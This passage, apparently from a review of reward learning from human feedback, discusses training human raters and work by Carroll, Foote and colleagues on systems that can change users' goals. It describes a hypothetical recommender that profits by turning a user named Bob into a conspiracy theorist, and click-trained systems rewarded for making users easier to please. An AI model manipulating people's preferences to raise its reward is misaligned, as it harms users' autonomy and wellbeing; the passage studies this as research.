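A better fit didn't always produce a better reward function. After people were trained in partial return, the rewards inferred from their answers led to near-optimal behaviour less often than Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had expected, partly because the randomly generated clips included too few pairs in which only one clip reached the goal. Adding 50 artificial comparisons of this kind improved the results. In most of the other experiments, influencing people's answers improved the inferred rewards.

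People trained in regret said they agreed with their rule more often than people trained in partial return, averaging 6.3 and 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7. A designer who can use either model may therefore do better to assume regret and not train people than to teach them partial return, which they only partly accept.

### When the system changes the goal

The objection to influencing people is that a system that can change how they act may also change what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this with a Markov decision process in which the person's reward function can change, partly because of the system's actions.

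In one example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He would hate the first exposure, which earns the system a reward of −100, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later exposure at +100. If the system is trained to maximise the total reward over three or more steps, its best policy is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained on clicks over a long period have a similar incentive.

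With inverse reinforcement learning and a perfect model of how Bob chooses, an observer can correctly infer from his later behaviour that he now wants conspiracy theories. This doesn't settle the harder question of whether the system should serve the earlier Bob or the later one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to that question and find a weakness in each.

| What the system should maximise | Weakness |
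|---|---|
| Satisfaction by the person's goals at each moment | It can pay to replace the goals with ones that are easier to satisfy |
| Satisfaction by their final goals | Objections from their earlier self count for nothing |
| Satisfaction by their initial goals | The person may be unable to change their mind |
| Satisfaction by the goals they would have had without the system | The system can't help them find better goals, and may still influence them |
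| Satisfaction at each moment, without changing how their goals develop | The system can often do little or nothing |
| Immediate satisfaction only | Clickbait can still pay, and the system can't plan |
| Satisfaction by one set of goals, judged to be the right one | Somebody has to decide which goals are right |
| Outcomes that all the person's possible goals rank at least as high as inaction | Inaction may be the only option left |

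A system that ignores changes in a person's goals can still cause them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would come to hate that life. A system that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one even after he no longer wants to be.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues answer the objection for their own method by saying that they aim to change only how people express their goals, not the goals themselves. This differs from Bob's case, where the system gains by changing what he wants. But their experiments couldn't test whether goals stay the same, because the researchers assigned participants their rewards. Someone who spends weeks judging answers by a rule they only partly accept might begin to care about different things.

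Another reply is that influence can be good for people. Carroll and colleagues point to teaching and therapy, where changing someone is often the purpose. The robot that let a person see it fail also influenced them on purpose, but it corrected a false belief and both sides gained. The mathematics isn't always enough to distinguish such cases from manipulation. Carroll and colleagues note that the influence on Bob can seem desirable if we tell a different story about the same numbers.

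Chasnov and colleagues suggest choosing the machine's cost function to suit the person, for example by making a walking device minimise the wearer's effort. They say the algorithm may need to be restricted where the machine's objective conflicts with the person's goals. The choice of cost function matters because, in their third experiment, the machine could steer people without any information about what they wanted.

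Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose goals are changing without a theory of which goals should count. The comparison is weaker for a system trained on its users' reactions, because training can reward the system for making users easier to please.
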